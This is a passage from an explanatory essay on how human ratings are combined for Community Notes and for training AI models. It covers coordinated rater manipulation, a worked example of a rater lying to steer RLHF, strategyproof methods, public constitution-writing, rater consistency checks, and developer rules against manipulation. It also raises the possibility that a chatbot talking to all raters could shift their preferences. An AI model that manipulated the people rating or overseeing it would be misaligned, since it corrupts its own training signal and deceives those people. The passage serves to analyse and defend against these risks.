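Note A wins an ordinary vote, but Note B wins if both sides count equally, which is close to how the program scores quality. Counting the sides equally also gives a persuader less to gain from winning over the larger side. If he won over the rest of the left, Note B's support among all raters would rise from 70 to 94 per cent, but the average of its support on the two sides would rise only to 85 per cent.

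A group can block a note on Community Notes more easily than it can promote one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong and colleagues found in simulations that if 5 to 20 per cent of raters acted in bad faith, they could suppress helpful notes of their choice. To promote a bad note, some members of a group could first vote with the other side until the program misclassified them as opponents, and then the whole group could support the note.

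There is less evidence of what happens in practice. *Wired* reported in 2023 that some contributors were coordinating their ratings. In 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of X, said that governments and the media were gaming the system, but gave no evidence. X publishes the system's code and data, which helps both researchers and anyone trying to manipulate the system.

Requiring broad agreement also favours doing nothing. X can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, but a housing cooperative has to do something about a leaking roof even if its members disagree. If the same source misleads people on both sides, the rule will treat their shared mistake as high-quality information.

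### Removing the reason to lie

People who know how a developer will combine their ratings may misreport them to get the AI model they want. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) think this is not yet a major problem for chatbots, but expect it to become more important as AI systems take on higher-stakes decisions.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) gives an example with two raters. We can imagine that one cares only about detail and the other only about humour. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no humour. If both raters are honest, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the system chooses A.

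Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as he likes detail. A appears to be worth nothing to him, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. He gains a quarter of a unit by lying, and the other rater loses half a unit. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

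A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can sometimes give people only 1/*k* of the benefit of the best choice, or 1 per cent with 100 raters. This is because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater's preferences or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater and the other 99 want something else, nearly all the benefit is lost.

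To avoid this, they settle for a method under which raters gain very little by lying, and add assumptions. The program estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, such as detail or humour, and takes the median weight for each quality. It allows for uncertainty by judging each possible policy under the least favourable weights that fit the data. The most a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons.

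The proof assumes each person's score is a weighted sum of known qualities. It also assumes the AI can combine those qualities in any proportion, which isn't true if, for example, a more detailed answer leaves less room for jokes. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so we don't know how well the method works with real raters.

The median resists extreme answers, but it doesn't reflect how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, reading about the grant brought a gain on average but a loss for the median user, so the chatbot would leave it out. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best result as the number of raters grows, but their proof relies on the median being close to the mean in a large group. In the Pell Grant example, the median would not be close to the mean however many people took part.

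Wojtowicz and colleagues study simpler strategyproof methods. One is to pick a person at random and do what they want. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only if the lottery picks them. The developer doesn't have to run a lottery, since a single model can give everyone the same average benefit as the lottery. Another method is to hold a separate vote on each decision and record only which side each person takes, so exaggerating achieves nothing. This method also ignores how much people care.

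Paying people is another possibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can make honesty worthwhile even when nobody can check whether an answer is right, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

These methods stop raters from reporting false preferences, but they don't stop someone from changing what the raters prefer. If someone convinces the raters that jokes are unprofessional, the raters will honestly give humour a negative weight, and the system will follow them. Under a median rule, a persuader may have to convince a large share of the raters, which is harder than getting one rater to lie, but a chatbot that talks to all of them could do it.

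### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also ask people how a chatbot should behave in general. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. A model also compares answers in place of human raters. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide who contributes to the list.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write such a list. They chose participants to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules for an AI system and could add their own, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements supported by groups with different opinions and turned them into principles for training.

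About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's principles, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to everyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on nine measures and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse to answer. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, about respecting disability rights, to the list for its Claude 3 models.

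Most of Baum's concerns apply here too. The organisers chose which country to ask, wrote the first statements, removed unsuitable ones and reworded the rest. Each step was reasonable but gave them some control over the result. Publishing the original statements and votes lets outsiders check how much the organisers changed.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, and compared their judgments with its written rules. People mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some of the rules, but it decided which changes to make. This consultation would have given the public more power if OpenAI had agreed in advance to accept certain results.

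### Checking the answers before counting them

Before combining people's answers, a developer can test whether those answers reflect stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking some questions twice, varying the wording and order, and comparing each person's answers across related questions. In one existing dataset, a participant rated the same chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

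In a second dataset, 100 people had rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings the same person gave to two requests that meant roughly the same thing. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a similar request in different words. This figure of 16.7 per cent is based on only three pairs of requests, so the rate for other pairs could be quite different.

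When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent people would tend to make a chatbot stricter. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little chance to be inconsistent. A developer who wanted a stricter chatbot could also remove inconsistent raters and call it quality control, though this changes whose ratings count. Raters' demographics and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, which is somewhat reassuring.

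These checks don't detect every problem. Two people may each be consistent but understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting. Someone firmly persuaded by a chatbot will also pass, and someone still thinking about a hard question may fail.

*Aggregation* suggests recording how confident people are in each rating. The choice-blindness experiments support this, since people were less confident in the answers they later failed to correct. But giving confident answers more weight would favour dogmatic people and give everyone a reason to overstate their confidence.

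Organisers can check their own questions too. Jain (2026), in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, complains that interest groups often commission polls with loaded wording and hold back results they don't like. His magazine has experts from across the political spectrum review its questions, and it publishes everything it asks. Publishing everything is useful even with reviewers, who can catch a loaded question but can't stop a pollster from trying ten acceptable wordings and releasing only the most favourable result.

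### Developers' own rules

The previous safeguards protect how people's views are collected and combined. Developers can also restrict how their models influence those views. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibit the models from pursuing their own agendas by steering users. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. Models may write general political arguments but may not tailor political content to exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups.

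Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. Anthropic also asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. Businesses that build products with Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not use it to manipulate users against those users' interests.

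Both companies allow their models to argue one side of a question on request. This is reasonable for a student practising debate, but it also lets a campaign use the models to persuade people. In most of the persuasion experiments, the models argued the side that researchers had assigned them. A rule against a model having its own agenda does little to prevent this kind of use.

*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested whether 16 models from six developers follow their developers' own published rules. The researchers wrote prompts to test more than 100 rules and had each developer's own model judge the answers. They found gaps of up to 20 per cent between the rules and the models' behaviour. The test covered many kinds of rules, so it doesn't show how often models manipulate people.

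OpenAI tested its models' political objectivity in 2025 with about 500 questions on 100 subjects, some worded to provoke a biased answer. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to actual users showed any political bias. OpenAI designed the test itself and used one of its own models to grade the answers. An answer can also be politically neutral and still flatter or mislead the user.

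Tests of single answers would also miss the gradual influence that training on users' ratings can reward.
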